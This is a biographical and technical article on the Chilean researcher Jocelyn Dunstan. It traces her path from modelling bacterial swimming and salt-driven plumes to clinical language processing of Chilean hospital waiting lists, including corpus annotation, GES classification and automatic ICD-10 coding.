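# Jocelyn Dunstan: from applied mathematics at Cambridge to clinical language processing in Chile

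## Training in physics and the move to health data

Jocelyn Dunstan is a Chilean physicist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile who works in clinical natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of text that doctors and other staff write while caring for patients. She develops methods for medical text in Spanish. Dunstan, Villena and Bravo-Marquez note in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* that clinical decisions often depend on such free text, which is hard to analyse with traditional methods.

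Dunstan's later work uses annotated corpora, which are collections of texts in which people have marked the items that a program should learn to find. When she and her collaborators began annotating notes from Chilean hospital waiting lists, they marked clinical findings, abbreviations, body parts, medications and family members, according to her abstract for the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SORS* seminar series. The aim, she said in the Center for Mathematical Modeling's *Chilean Academy of Sciences Awards Jocelyn Dunstan with “Scientific Excellence” Prize*, is "to teach computers automatically to detect key patient information".

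Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the stretches of text that name things of a given type, such as diseases or medicines. Given the note "type 2 diabetes, on metformin", an NER program should mark the first three words as a disease and the last as a medicine. Researchers usually score such programs with F1, which combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the program's finds that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true items that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

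F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a set of notes contains ten mentions of diseases, and a program marks eight stretches of text, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than the ordinary average is. A program that marked only one disease, correctly, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 would be about 0.18.

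Many current NER programs start from a pre-trained language model. Developers first train the model on a large amount of general or medical text, so that it learns the patterns of the language, and then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller set of annotated examples.

Dunstan worked in fluid mechanics before she moved to health data. She took her bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at the Universidad de Chile, where Rodrigo Soto supervised her. She did her doctorate in the Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics at Cambridge, on a fellowship from Becas Chile, the Chilean government's scholarship programme. Her supervisor was Raymond Goldstein, whose lab lists her as a former student with a PhD in 2015. At both universities she studied how bacteria and the fluid around them affect each other.

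### A bacterium as two spheres

A swimming bacterium cannot coast because viscosity far outweighs inertia at its scale. The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia with those of viscosity, is about 10⁻⁵ for *Escherichia coli* in water, according to *Modelo Hidrodinámico de Bacterias Interactuando con Superficies y Partículas Micrométricas* (2010), a thesis that Soto supervised. With inertia left out of the equations, the total force and torque on the bacterium are zero at every instant, and its velocity depends only on the forces at that instant.

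*E. coli* drives itself forward with a bundle of rotating filaments, the flagella, while its body turns the other way. Far from any surface it swims roughly straight at about 20 micrometres per second. Near a solid wall it swims in circles, clockwise to an observer looking down on the wall. Earlier researchers had explained the circles: head and flagella rotate in opposite directions, drag is stronger near the wall, and the combination produces a net force toward the centre of the circle. Their models, however, either held the swimmer at a fixed height or let it crash into the wall and stop. Dunstan, Miño and colleagues (2018), in *A two-sphere model for bacteria swimming near solid surfaces*, looked for the simplest swimmer that would find its own way to the wall and circle there. (The date is that of a later copy. Dunstan's address on the paper is still Soto's physics department in Santiago.)

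The team modelled the bacterium as two spheres joined by a rigid rod that has no drag. The head sphere has a radius of 1 micrometre, close to that of a sphere with the same drag as the cell body. The tail sphere, which represents the flagella, has a radius of 0.5 micrometres, which the team called rather arbitrary. The centres of the spheres are 2 micrometres apart. A force of 1.13 piconewtons pushes the tail along the rod. The team chose this value so that the model swims at the observed 20 micrometres per second in open water. The rod also applies equal and opposite torques to the two spheres, with a magnitude taken from measurements on real cells.

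The swimmer's motion then follows from balancing the forces and torques on each sphere. The rod exerts equal and opposite forces on the head and tail. On each sphere, the rod's force cancels the fluid's force, which on the tail includes the propulsion. Torques balance in the same way. Because the rod is rigid, the spheres must also turn together about any axis perpendicular to it, though each can spin freely around the rod. In slow viscous flow, forces and torques depend linearly on velocities, so these conditions form a set of linear equations. A computer solves them for the velocities, moves the swimmer a small step, and repeats.

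Far from the wall the result is a straight path with the spheres spinning in opposite directions. Near it, the drag on each sphere depends on height, and each sphere also sits in the flow that the other one creates, as the wall modifies it. The model improves here on a common shortcut, which shrinks the swimmer to a pair of opposite forces at a single point. That shortcut correctly gives an attraction toward the wall, but one that grows without limit as the height *h* goes to zero. If the two forces *f* keep a finite separation *L*, the downward speed in a fluid of viscosity *η* is instead

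3*f L h*³ / [2π*η*(*L*² + 4*h*²)^(5/2)]

which vanishes at the wall. The runaway attraction comes from shrinking the swimmer first and lowering it afterwards. Even the corrected formula fails very close to the surface, where the thin film of fluid under each sphere dominates, so the full model adds separate expressions for that film.

When the model used perfectly smooth spheres, the swimmer reached the wall, the drag became infinite, and all motion stopped, as in some earlier models. Real cells are rough at the scale of nanometres, and electrochemical forces also keep them slightly off the surface. Dunstan and her co-authors therefore stopped the downward motion at a gap of 10 nanometres, roughly consistent with measured gaps of some tens of nanometres.

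After that change, the swimmer settled into one of three behaviours, depending on its starting height and angle. If it started near the wall and pointed toward it, it circled in contact with the wall at 9.8 micrometres per second, with a radius of curvature of 15.8 micrometres. If it started at a somewhat higher angle, it circled about half a micrometre above the wall at its full open-water speed, with a radius of 12.9 micrometres. It swam away if the starting angle was steeper still. Dunstan and her colleagues knew of no experiment that had identified the hovering circles as a separate state, possibly because the two radii are so similar and the height is hard to measure.

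The paper's range for the radius, 8 to 50 micrometres, comes from varying the assumed gap from 4 to 20 nanometres while keeping the cell the same. Experiments do show a wide scatter of radii, and Dunstan and colleagues suggested that differences in roughness from cell to cell might be responsible. That is a reasonable guess, but it makes agreement with observation a weak test, since observations could easily fall within a sixfold range produced by adjusting one number. The calculation is also imprecise because it neglects terms of the order of the squared ratio of sphere radius to rod length, which is a quarter for the head sphere. The model is better at explaining why circling happens at all, because it needs only counter-rotation, a push, and a wall to produce it.

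### Plumes from bacteria that cannot swim

Dunstan's Cambridge work began with an unexplained flow in suspensions of *Photobacterium phosphoreum*, a marine bacterium that glows when it has oxygen. In a thin upright glass chamber open to the air, the cells use up their oxygen and go dark within minutes, and then bright blue plumes sink from the surface. The laboratory strain had no flagella and could not swim, so the plumes could not be bioconvection, a similar-looking pattern in which microbes swim up toward air or light and make the top layer heavy enough to sink. *Evaporation-driven convective flows in suspensions of non-motile bacteria* (Dunstan, Lee and colleagues, 2017) examines what else could make the top layer heavy.

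The plumes might have formed because the light-producing reaction, or another part of the cells' metabolism, released a dense product that sank. Other researchers had explained plumes in non-swimming *E. coli* similarly. To test this idea, the team tried a strain of *Serratia* that neither swims nor glows, then polystyrene beads 3 micrometres across in the same growth medium, and both produced plumes. When the researchers sealed the top of the chamber except for one small hole, the plume formed at the hole with both bacteria and beads.

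That pointed to evaporation, and two further controls showed its role. Beads in pure water made no plumes in 27 hours, so cooling by evaporation was too weak to drive the flow. The team obtained this result three times. Beads in salt water made no plumes in ten hours when a layer of mineral oil stopped evaporation. The plumes needed both salt and evaporation. As water evaporates from the surface, the salt stays behind, and the top layer grows denser until it sinks.

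The beads also explained why the plumes were dark, even though particles look bright under the team's lighting. While salt builds up at the surface, the beads slowly settle out of the top layer, so the fluid that later sinks has none in it. If that is right, larger beads should leave a thicker clear layer and make wider plumes. Settling speed grows with the square of the radius, so beads of 6 micrometres fall four times as fast as beads of 3 micrometres. The plumes measured 0.590 and 0.152 millimetres across, a ratio of 3.9, which the dense-product idea would not have predicted.

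What remained open was whether ordinary evaporation at room temperature is strong enough, and how the plumes get their spacing. For that the team wrote a mathematical model that couples the equations of fluid flow to an equation for the salt, which the flow carries along while it diffuses, under a surface that slowly drops as water leaves. The central quantity is the salinity Rayleigh number:

Ra = *β c g d*³ / (*D ν*)

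Here *c* is the initial salt concentration, *β* measures how much salt raises the density, *g* is gravity and *d* is the depth of the fluid. These drive the sinking. In the denominator, *D* is the rate at which salt diffuses, which smooths out differences in salt, and *ν* is the viscosity divided by the density, which resists motion. The layer overturns when Ra exceeds a critical value.

The team found that value using linear stability analysis. They computed the salt profile of a motionless layer after an hour of evaporation, added a tiny wave-like disturbance, and calculated whether it would grow or die away. The wavelength that grows fastest gives the expected distance between plumes. The critical number was 38,000, which in a chamber 1 centimetre deep corresponds to a salt concentration of only 0.0005%. A 1% solution is about two thousand times the threshold. The team also simulated the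 full equations to follow the plumes after they formed, and the simulated plumes merged as they do in the laboratory.

| Quantity | Experiment with beads | Stability analysis | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plume spacing, 1% salt | 0.67 ± 0.06 cm | 1.05 cm | 0.83 ± 0.17 cm |
| Plume spacing, 0.1% salt | 1.58 ± 0.08 cm | 1.43 cm | – |
| Least salt that gives plumes | 0.01% | 0.0005% | between 0.0001% and 0.001% |
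| Time to first plumes, 1% salt | within 15 minutes | – | within 15 minutes |
| Time to first plumes, 0.1% salt | 1 to 2 hours | – | 45 minutes |

Theory and experiment agree fairly well on the spacing between plumes, and in both, weaker solutions give wider gaps and later plumes. But the lowest salt concentration at which plumes were visible was about twenty times the predicted threshold. Dunstan and colleagues attribute this partly to drag from the chamber's glass walls, which a two-dimensional model leaves out. The plumes' speed may also explain the difference, since in the simulations plumes at 0.001% salt move at around a ten-thousandth of a micrometre per second, far too slowly to measure.

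The finding matters to microbiologists because plumes can appear within 15 minutes, about as long as many laboratory experiments last, so an open dish may have unintended currents in it. Salt is not essential, since *Serratia* made plumes in a medium with little of it. Any dissolved substance that accumulates at the surface will produce them. The authors expected the cells' own movement to overwhelm the effect in bacteria that swim strongly toward air.

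### From fluids to obesity

By the time that paper appeared, Dunstan had left the field. While at Cambridge, she went to seminars at the Center for Diet and Activity Research that first drew her toward public health and obesity prevention, according to *Despedida, Dr. Dunstan*, a farewell notice from the Global Obesity Prevention Center. She joined that center, part of the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore, shortly after finishing her doctorate in the autumn of 2015. She spent about a year there as a postdoctoral fellow, training in systems science, which studies a problem such as obesity as the product of many interacting causes. She said one of her most memorable moments there was realising that she "wasn't a typical physicist anymore."

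Her fellowship had three projects, each with its own mentor, according to the Global Obesity Prevention Center's *Jocelyn Dunstan, PhD, MSc*. She worked with Brian Schwartz on a study of obesity and epigenetics in 430 children in Pennsylvania. The data included body measurements, interviews about food and exercise, and saliva samples. The researchers used the saliva to measure methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that can affect gene activity, in five candidate genes. She worked with Jessica Jones-Smith to compare childhood obesity across California counties with the local mix of healthy and unhealthy food outlets. In the third project, under Thomas Glass, she studied which categories of food best predict how common obesity is in different countries. This is the project that became a journal article.

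Dunstan, Fallah-Fini and colleagues (2016) presented an early version of the project as a poster, *Food category consumption and obesity prevalence across countries*, at the American Physical Society's March 2016 meeting in Baltimore. They argued that machine learning suited the question because it let them use the data to find which groups of foods best describe the prevalence of obesity, without first forming a hypothesis to test. Until then, Dunstan had worked in nearly the opposite way. In the plume study, each experiment, such as sealing the chamber or replacing the bacteria with beads, ruled out one possible cause, and the equations followed from the mechanism that was left. Researchers can't run experiments like these on national food sales.

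The finished study, *Predicting nationwide obesity from food sales using machine learning* (Dunstan, Aguirre Jerez and colleagues, 2020), was motivated by the expense of national surveys that weigh and measure people. Few countries can run such surveys often, whereas sales figures are cheap and come out regularly. If sales of a few kinds of food were enough to estimate the share of people with obesity, a government could follow the trend between surveys.

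The team used data from 79 countries and tried three methods that can capture nonlinear relationships. Support vector regression fits a curve while ignoring errors below a set size. Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees, each of which learns from a different random sample of the data. Extreme gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers judged the predictions by their absolute error, which is the distance between predicted and actual prevalence, and by the proportion of countries with satisfactory predictions. The second measure matters because a good average can hide a few countries where the method fails badly, and a health ministry cares about the prediction for its own country.

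Baked goods and flours were the most useful category for prediction, followed by cheese and then carbonated drinks. A category can rank high because it causes weight gain or because it is associated with something else that differs between countries, such as income or urban life, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between these explanations. National totals also don't show who ate what. These limitations don't matter for estimating prevalence between surveys, as long as the relationship holds steady, but they do matter if a government wants to know which food to tax. The 2016 poster described studying the main causes of obesity without experiments on the population, which is more than this kind of method can do.

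The Global Obesity Prevention Center credited Dunstan with combining her approaches from mathematics and physics with its own methods. During the fellowship, she said she planned to model obesity in whole populations and predict the results of public health measures. She traced her interest in the link between obesity and the body's microbes to her years of work with bacteria. The published obesity study draws little on fluid mechanics. She then left Baltimore for a post at the Universidad de Chile's School of Public Health, where she planned a project closer to her earlier way of working, calculating how common obesity would become in Chile at different levels of sugary drink consumption.

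Dunstan also continued to work on the problem of scarce surveys. Her publication list at the Universidad Católica, *Jocelyn Mariel Dunstan*, includes a 2024 article, *The problem of estimation and forecasting of obesity prevalence using sparsely collected data*. While the food-sales study added a second, cheaper source of information, the later paper examines how to estimate and forecast obesity prevalence from data that researchers collect infrequently.

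## The Universidad de Chile years and the hospital waiting lists

By August 2018, Dunstan was back at the Universidad de Chile and working on machine learning in medicine. That month she argued in *Machine learning y sus aplicaciones en la clínica* (Dunstan Escudero, 2018) that clinicians and computing specialists need to develop tools together. By June 2019 she belonged to the Center for Medical Informatics and Telemedicine (CIMT) in the Faculty of Medicine (Moreno, 2019). By November 2020 she was also working at the Center for Mathematical Modeling (CMM), which financed the waiting-list project she had started in 2018. An undated profile, Underline's *Jocelyn Dunstan*, also lists her as an assistant professor at the university's Data & Artificial Intelligence Initiative. By July 2023 her affiliation on *Automatic Coding at Scale* (Villena, Rojas and colleagues, 2023) was the Pontificia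 Universidad Católica de Chile, though she remained a CMM researcher.

The Center for Mathematical Modeling describes its mission as creating mathematics in response to problems in other sciences, industry and public policy. It is part of the Faculty of Physical and Mathematical Sciences, has eight partner universities, and is an international laboratory of the French research agency CNRS. Dunstan built a language-processing group there that included some members from the CIMT and aimed to create a clinical text mining unit for Chile.

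The group's members had degrees in quite different fields, according to the Center for Mathematical Modeling. Fabián Villena had a master's in medical informatics. Dunstan supervised his thesis, *Automatic Referral Classification for the Chilean Waiting List* (Villena Rodríguez, 2021), and he later led the work on the nationwide coding system. In 2022 he began a doctorate under Dunstan and the computer scientist Felipe Bravo-Marquez, according to Bravo-Marquez's profile at ANID, Chile's research funding agency. Pablo Báez, who had a doctorate in biomedical sciences, led the papers that introduced the group's annotated corpus. Matías Rojas, a computer scientist, led much of the later work on named entity recognition. Fredy Núñez, who had a doctorate in linguistics, wrote about the waiting lists with Báez and Dunstan and later worked on a corpus from occupational health.

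### What the lists hide

About three quarters of Chileans rely on the public health system. To see a specialist, they need a general practitioner to write a referral giving the reason. Since 2006, a law known as GES (Explicit Health Guarantees) has set maximum waiting times for a list of health problems, which has grown to 85. As Dunstan, Villena and colleagues point out in *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* (2021), the list includes cataracts but not glaucoma, although both can cause blindness. Hospitals face fines if they mishandle GES cases, so those patients move through the system much faster. Everyone else joins the non-GES list, where 1,661,826 people were waiting to see a specialist in 2017, with an average wait of more than 400 days.

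In 2019, 34,305 people died while on the non-GES list, or 1% of the total, and 830 died while on the GES list, or 1.6%. These figures don't measure how many deaths the waiting caused, and the higher GES percentage may only mean that the plan covers more serious illnesses. A more informative earlier study, which Dunstan co-wrote, followed nearly a million non-GES patients and found a statistical association between longer waits and higher mortality.

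Hospitals send the non-GES list to a national registry as spreadsheets. Officials can easily count how many people are waiting for an eye doctor, because the specialty has its own column. Counting how many of them have glaucoma is much harder, because the suspected diagnosis is free text, full of abbreviations, local jargon and spelling mistakes. If the health ministry could count diseases, it would know which patients might manage with a remote consultation, or which ones should go first.

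Baez, Arancibia and colleagues reported in *Natural language processing for clinical text in Spanish* (2022) that the waiting lists grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. Monitoring also remained incomplete. In *Lista de espera oncológica* (2024), Dunstan, Carrasco and Peña described cancer care as a succession of waiting lists, most of them without even approximate waiting times.

### The Chilean Waiting List Corpus

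The group needed an annotated corpus to train NER programs on referrals. It began with a pilot of 150 hospital referrals, which Báez, Villena and colleagues described in *Construcción de recursos de texto para la identificación automática de información clínica*. The larger result was the first annotated corpus of Chilean clinical text, which Báez, Villena and colleagues (2020) released to other researchers in *The Chilean Waiting List Corpus*.

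The text came from a freedom-of-information request that the group sent in 2018 to all 29 of Chile's health services, asking for their non-GES waiting lists. Twenty-three sent them, with patients' identities already removed. The lists contained 5,176,858 referrals with 994,946 different reasons. The group drew its sample only from reasons longer than 100 characters, which left 107,235 candidates. It then discarded text that broke off or only copied a standard disease name, and checked again for personal information.

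The length rule gave the annotators more to mark in each referral, but it also made the corpus unrepresentative. Its referrals average 40 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 5.3 in the group's later classification study.

The team first tested draft annotation guidelines on 25 referrals. Then, each week for three weeks, three third-year medical students all annotated the same new batch of 50 referrals. After each batch, the team retrained the students and revised the guidelines. A medical doctor then annotated those 150 referrals independently and discussed the differences with the team. In the production stage, the students marked simple items such as abbreviations and body parts, and the doctor handled whatever needed more clinical knowledge.

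The doctor, a dentist, the postdoctoral researcher who wrote the guidelines and the principal investigator settled disagreements by going through every annotation together until they agreed. A batch of 150 referrals took them about six hours at first and about three by the fourth round.

The team measured agreement with F1, in a strict and a relaxed form. If one person marks "breast cancer" as a disease and another marks only "cancer", only the relaxed version counts this as a match. Compared with the final annotations, the students' strict scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the student and the type of item. The doctor scored at least 0.95 on every type, but these scores are somewhat inflated because the final version started from the doctor's annotations and the doctor helped revise them. The group had no second doctor to annotate the same texts, and used the joint sessions to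 compensate.

The finished corpus had 900 referrals with 9,029 entities, about ten per referral. The annotators marked diseases, findings, procedures, medications, body parts, family members and abbreviations. They also added 385 attributes, mostly to mark diseases or symptoms as ruled out (256 cases) or procedures as pending (126). Finally, they linked 284 pairs of entities, such as a disease and the relative who had it.

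Of the entities, 32.2% were nested, meaning that they lay inside another entity. Take this invented referral: "Kidney cancer, HTA, awaiting kidney ultrasound." HTA is the Spanish abbreviation for high blood pressure. An annotator would mark it like this:

| Text | Main entity | Nested entity |
|---|---|---|
| kidney cancer | Disease | "kidney", a body part |
| HTA | Disease | "HTA", an abbreviation |
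| kidney ultrasound | Diagnostic procedure, pending | "kidney", a body part |

An ordinary NER program gives each word exactly one label. It can treat the first "kidney" as the beginning of a disease or as a body part, but not both. The usual file format for training such programs has the same restriction, so researchers commonly keep the longest entity and drop whatever is inside it. Here both body parts would disappear, and HTA would arbitrarily lose one of its labels.

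Báez and colleagues avoided this by training separate models for diseases, medications and abbreviations. The disease model can mark "HTA" as a disease while the abbreviation model marks it as an abbreviation. A disease inside another disease would still be a problem. Each model was a neural network that processed the sentence in both directions and then output the most plausible sequence of labels. Each word was input as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar numbers.

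With embeddings from both Wikipedia and Chilean referrals, the separate models reached an F1 of 0.92 for abbreviations, 0.77 for diseases and 0.75 for medications. A single model for all three scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.73. These scores are not fully comparable, because the single model's test left out the nested entities that its format couldn't hold. Without embeddings from the referrals, the separate model for medications scored 0.58, though on only 53 mentions.

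The group later extended the corpus to 9,000 referrals and continued to work on the nesting problem. In *Simple Yet Powerful*, Rojas, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2022) found that separate models matched or outperformed more elaborate designs on three corpora. They argued that researchers had overestimated the complicated methods because they hadn't compared them with this simple approach. They also found that the usual scores measured the detection of nested entities poorly, and proposed others. In *Assessing the Limits of Straightforward Models*, Rojas, Carrino and colleagues (2022) used pre-trained language models specific to the field to reach an F1 of 0.83 on the Waiting List Corpus, the best result on it at the time.

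### Finding patients on the wrong list

While the corpus was growing, the group also worked on the narrower question of whether a patient had a right to guaranteed care, which didn't require finding every disease in the referral.

In most hospitals someone, typically a nurse, checks by hand whether GES covers a patient, comparing the suspected diagnosis and the patient's age with the official list. The match is often indirect. A 36-year-old with *colelitiasis* (gallstones) has a guarantee because GES covers preventive gallbladder removal from ages 35 to 49, and the details of that entry list gallstones under another name. A nurse who misses the connection puts the patient on the slower waiting list. In 2018 Chile's health regulator estimated that around 10% of patients with GES diagnoses were not getting the priority they were legally entitled to.

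The South East Metropolitan Health Service in Santiago gave the group 2,105,129 past referrals, of which staff had classified 375,969 as GES. The program turned each referral into a list of 300 numbers by averaging the embeddings of its words, with more weight on distinctive words such as "cancer" than on common ones such as "the". It then passed these numbers and the patient's age to a random forest, one of the methods Dunstan had used in her work on food sales.

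Dunstan and colleagues trained their embeddings on non-GES referrals from the 23 health services, which they put at nearly 11 million, about twice the figure in the corpus paper. They compared these embeddings with ones trained on a general Spanish collection of two billion words, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen GES referral higher than a randomly chosen non-GES one. The Chilean embeddings reached 0.94 and the general ones 0.90, although the Chilean text was about 36 times smaller.

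The model found 90% of the GES cases in past referrals it had not seen, and 67% of the referrals it marked as GES were right. But the labels in those records came from the same routine process whose errors the system was supposed to catch. For a better test, three experts labelled 941 new referrals, and Dunstan settled their disagreements using the regulator's documents. Here, 92% of the model's GES decisions were right, but it found only 55% of the GES cases. Many of the cases it missed were referrals for cataract surgery, one of the most common GES problems. The team suspected that the model had learned the ages in its training data too closely.

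The paper's headline F1 of 0.85 is an average weighted toward non-GES cases, which were more numerous. The F1 for GES cases alone was 0.69. The paper first describes recall of GES cases as possibly the most critical measure, but then gives precision as the main goal, even if recall was relatively low. Favoring precision is defensible for a second check on a nurse's work, since too many false alarms would soon make the nurse stop looking. But it also means that when the system flagged no errors in a list, this was weak evidence that the list had none.

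The team put the system into use at Hospital Sótero del Río, one of Chile's biggest hospitals. The person in charge of the list uploaded a spreadsheet, and the program checked only the referrals that staff had classified as non-GES. It flagged any that it classified as GES, and the user accepted or rejected each suggestion. In seven months of voluntary use, it checked 4,472 referrals and flagged 129. It was right about 87 of these, or about two-thirds, so staff corrected 1.9% of the referrals checked. The trial can't show how many errors both staff and the program missed.

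The hospital's staff helped design the interface, and the team named it "Nur-i" after Nury, the person who classified the referrals. The program took about 10 minutes to process 1,000 referrals, compared with 120 minutes for an expert. Villena Rodríguez also trained a model to recognise urgent cases, which hospitals must prioritise even when GES does not cover them.

### A code for every disease

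In January 2021 Dunstan spoke at Congreso Futuro, a large Chilean science festival, to an online audience of more than three thousand. She talked about turning medical text into standard codes, which would make health policy easier to plan, according to the Center for Mathematical Modeling's *Jocelyn Dunstan in Congreso Futuro* (2021). Clinical coding assigns each disease in a record a code from a standard classification, usually the World Health Organization's ICD-10. ICD-10 categories have three-character codes, such as K02 for tooth decay, and a fourth character gives the subcategory.

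NER finds mentions of diseases but doesn't match different phrases for the same disease. In *Entity normalization in a Spanish medical corpus using a UMLS-based lexicon* (2024), the group automatically linked each mention in 2,000 referrals from the corpus to a concept in a large collection of medical vocabularies. Three medical students then checked the links by hand. The 2023 coding system applied a similar idea nationally. In November 2022 the national waiting list had records of 18,716,629 referrals for a new specialist consultation, and only 30.7% contained an ICD-10 code.

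Villena and colleagues split the task into two steps. First, an NER model, trained mainly on the Waiting List Corpus, finds the diseases. Then a search engine looks up each one in an index that lists many alternative names for each ICD-10 code. The names come from ICD-10 itself, medical vocabularies, a dictionary built up while the health ministry coded causes of death, and a hand-made list of abbreviations. The search engine picks the code whose names best match the mention. Human coders work in a similar way, and the index lets the team add medical knowledge without retraining the NER model.

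The paper's own example is a 60-year-old patient with an incisional hernia and a history of "dm 2" and morbid obesity. The NER model finds three diseases, and the search engine gives each a code:

| Mention found | Code proposed | Name in ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| *hernia incisional* | K43.2 | Incisional hernia |
| *dm 2* | E11 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus |
| *obesidad mórbida* | E66.8 | Other obesity |

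The team scored the system with mean average precision (MAP). For each referral, the calculation goes down the system's list of codes. At every correct code it notes the share of codes so far that are right. It adds up these values and divides by the number of codes that the human experts assigned:

AP = Σ P(*k*) · rel(*k*) / (number of correct codes)

Here P(*k*) is the precision over the first *k* codes, and rel(*k*) is 1 if the *k*th code is correct and 0 if not. MAP is the average over all referrals.

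Suppose the experts had chosen E66.9, unspecified obesity, for this patient. The first two codes would be correct and the third wrong, giving (1/1 + 2/2)/3 = 0.67. If only the three-character categories counted, all three would match and the score would be 1. Errors early in the list lower the score more. If only the hernia code, which comes first, were wrong, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.39. Penalising early errors makes sense for search engines, which rank results by how well they match. But this system lists codes in the order the diseases appear in the text, so the penalty depends partly on which disease the doctor wrote first.

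Two clinical coders assigned codes to 1,188 referrals for the test. For broad categories, the system agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other, with a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.83 in both cases. For exact subcategories, the system's MAP was 0.63, clearly lower than the 0.75 between the coders.

The system did best where doctors wrote short, specific diagnoses, as in much of dentistry, and worst where referrals were vague or included clutter such as phone numbers and addresses. Its score in paediatric traumatology was only 0.29, but that was based on about eleven referrals. The coders assigned codes to whole referrals without marking the words that justified them, so the test couldn't distinguish errors in finding diseases in the text from errors in matching them to codes.

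Chile's Ministry of Health was a partner in the project, and two of the paper's six authors worked in its Department of Statistics and Health Information. Internal rules prevented the ministry from sending patient data to cloud companies or university computing clusters, so the team ran everything on a single machine with a graphics processor on the ministry's premises. The system coded all 18.7 million referrals, and the team set up a workflow to process new ones as they arrived. Villena and colleagues wrote that the system had gone into production but reported no results from routine use, and it is unclear whether the ministry still runs it. In November 2023 Dunstan said that this kind of coding lets the ministry make heat maps of consultations and share statistics internationally.

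### The Adelina Gutiérrez prize

Dunstan received the Chilean Academy of Sciences' 2022 Adelina Gutiérrez prize in exact sciences on 29 November 2023 for the Waiting List Corpus. The prize, named after a Chilean astrophysicist, is for women scientists under 40, and Dunstan had applied once before without success. By the time she received it, the corpus had led to a best-paper award at a conference and to the work with the ministry. The Chilean Safety Association, which deals with accidents at work, was also using the material. Dunstan told the Center for Mathematical Modeling that the corpus was "a work of many people, very collective".

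## The post at the Universidad Católica and later clinical research

Dunstan had already moved to the Universidad Católica when she received the prize. She appears under human-oriented systems and computing in a July 2023 faculty list, Ingeniería UC's *Claustro profesores, área Ciencia de la Computación*. Her post there is a joint appointment between the Department of Computer Science and the Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering. She is now an associate professor, according to *Claudio Felipe Aracena Cornejo*, the research agency ANID's profile of one of her former doctoral students.

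Dunstan kept her CMM affiliation and also works with two other research institutes. She is a researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), which studies data and how to use it, and takes on projects for outside organisations. Through IMFD, Bravo-Marquez helped Chile's Supreme Court develop a program that classifies rulings and advised the Inter-American Development Bank on machine learning in education, according to ANID's *Felipe José Bravo Márquez*.

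The second, the Millennium Institute for Intelligent Healthcare Engineering (iHEALTH), mainly develops medical imaging. Its researchers try to make scans cheaper, faster and more informative, and one of its five research lines combines images with other patient data. Dunstan's role there is less clear. Her profile page, *Jocelyn Dunstan*, from her time at the Universidad de Chile, listed her as a researcher at the institute. But iHEALTH's December 2024 list of associate, assistant and senior researchers does not include her, so she may have a looser affiliation.

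Several of her collaborators belong to Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), but there is no sign that she does. The tables of researchers by research line in CENIA's *Memoria año 2022* (2023), *Memoria año 2023* (2024) and *Memoria año 2024* (2025) all include Bravo-Marquez but not Dunstan. A colleague's CV from IEA UC (2026), the university's applied ethics institute, describes a joint project with Dunstan and Claudia López, and gives López's affiliation as CENIA and Dunstan's as computer science, IMFD and iHealth. Dunstan's institutional connection to CENIA is indirect, through iHealth and IMFD, which CENIA listed in 2022 among its partners in joint funding proposals.

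### Doctoral students and Spanish clinical language models

Claudio Aracena finished his doctorate in engineering systems at the Universidad de Chile in 2025 and is now an assistant professor at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Dunstan's name is on the record of his thesis, *Development of pre-trained language models for clinical NLP in spanish* (2024). Most research on clinical language models had dealt with English. Aracena asked whether a Spanish model should learn from clinical notes alone or from a mixture of clinical, biomedical and general writing.

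He assembled more than a billion tokens from 7.1 million occupational health records, the largest known collection of Spanish clinical text for pre-training. He then trained some models on the records from scratch. For others, he continued training an existing model on them, so that it kept what it had learned from general Spanish.

The model that did best on Chilean NER tasks was one Aracena made by continuing to train BETO, a general Spanish model, on the occupational records. Larger models did better on clinical text from other Spanish-speaking sources. In his tests, mixing general text with clinical or biomedical text worked better than using clinical text alone. For a hospital, this means that local notes help most when the model will be used on notes from the same country, but they don't replace general Spanish text.

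Aracena also wanted to test what a model had learned about medicine without first training it for a task. His method used distances in a graph that links related medical concepts. Two kinds of pneumonia might be two links apart, while pneumonia and a broken wrist would be much further apart. If the model has learned how diseases are related, its internal representations of the two pneumonias should be much closer together than those of pneumonia and a broken wrist.

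Dunstan took up another test of this type in *Clinical Analogy Resolution Performance for Foundation Language Models*, which appeared in April 2025, according to *Jocelyn Dunstan*. In an analogy question, a model is given one pair of terms and must complete another, such as "insulin is to diabetes as what is to asthma?" A model that answers "an inhaled bronchodilator" has learned the relation between a treatment and a disease, not only that two words often occur together. Such questions are easy to score because each has a known answer. They don't test whether a model can handle the abbreviations and spelling mistakes of a real referral, so they complement tests on clinical tasks but can't replace them.

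Fabián Villena, whose doctorate Dunstan supervises with Bravo-Marquez, trained as a dentist before turning to medical informatics. He previously worked at the Universidad San Sebastián. By 2026 he was an assistant professor at the Universidad Católica's dentistry school and still a doctoral candidate, according to Odontología UC's *Dr. Fabián Villena*. His research focuses on Spanish clinical text in places where data are limited, as do the two recent studies he led with both supervisors.

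### Choosing a method when data are scarce

The first of these studies, from March 2025, began with a practical difficulty. Two kinds of data can improve a clinical language model. Unlabelled referrals teach it how doctors write, and labelled ones, which come with the right answer, teach it a particular task. Privacy rules or incompatible computer systems leave many hospitals with only one kind, or neither. Dunstan and colleagues took data from Chile's waiting lists and withheld parts of it to imitate three situations:

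| Available data | Typical institution | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled and labelled referrals | Health ministry or large provider | Continue pre-training, then fine-tune |
| Labelled referrals only | Medium-sized provider with separate data systems | Fine-tune an existing model |
| Neither | Provider whose records system blocks access to the data, or anyone facing a new task | Write instructions for a large language model |

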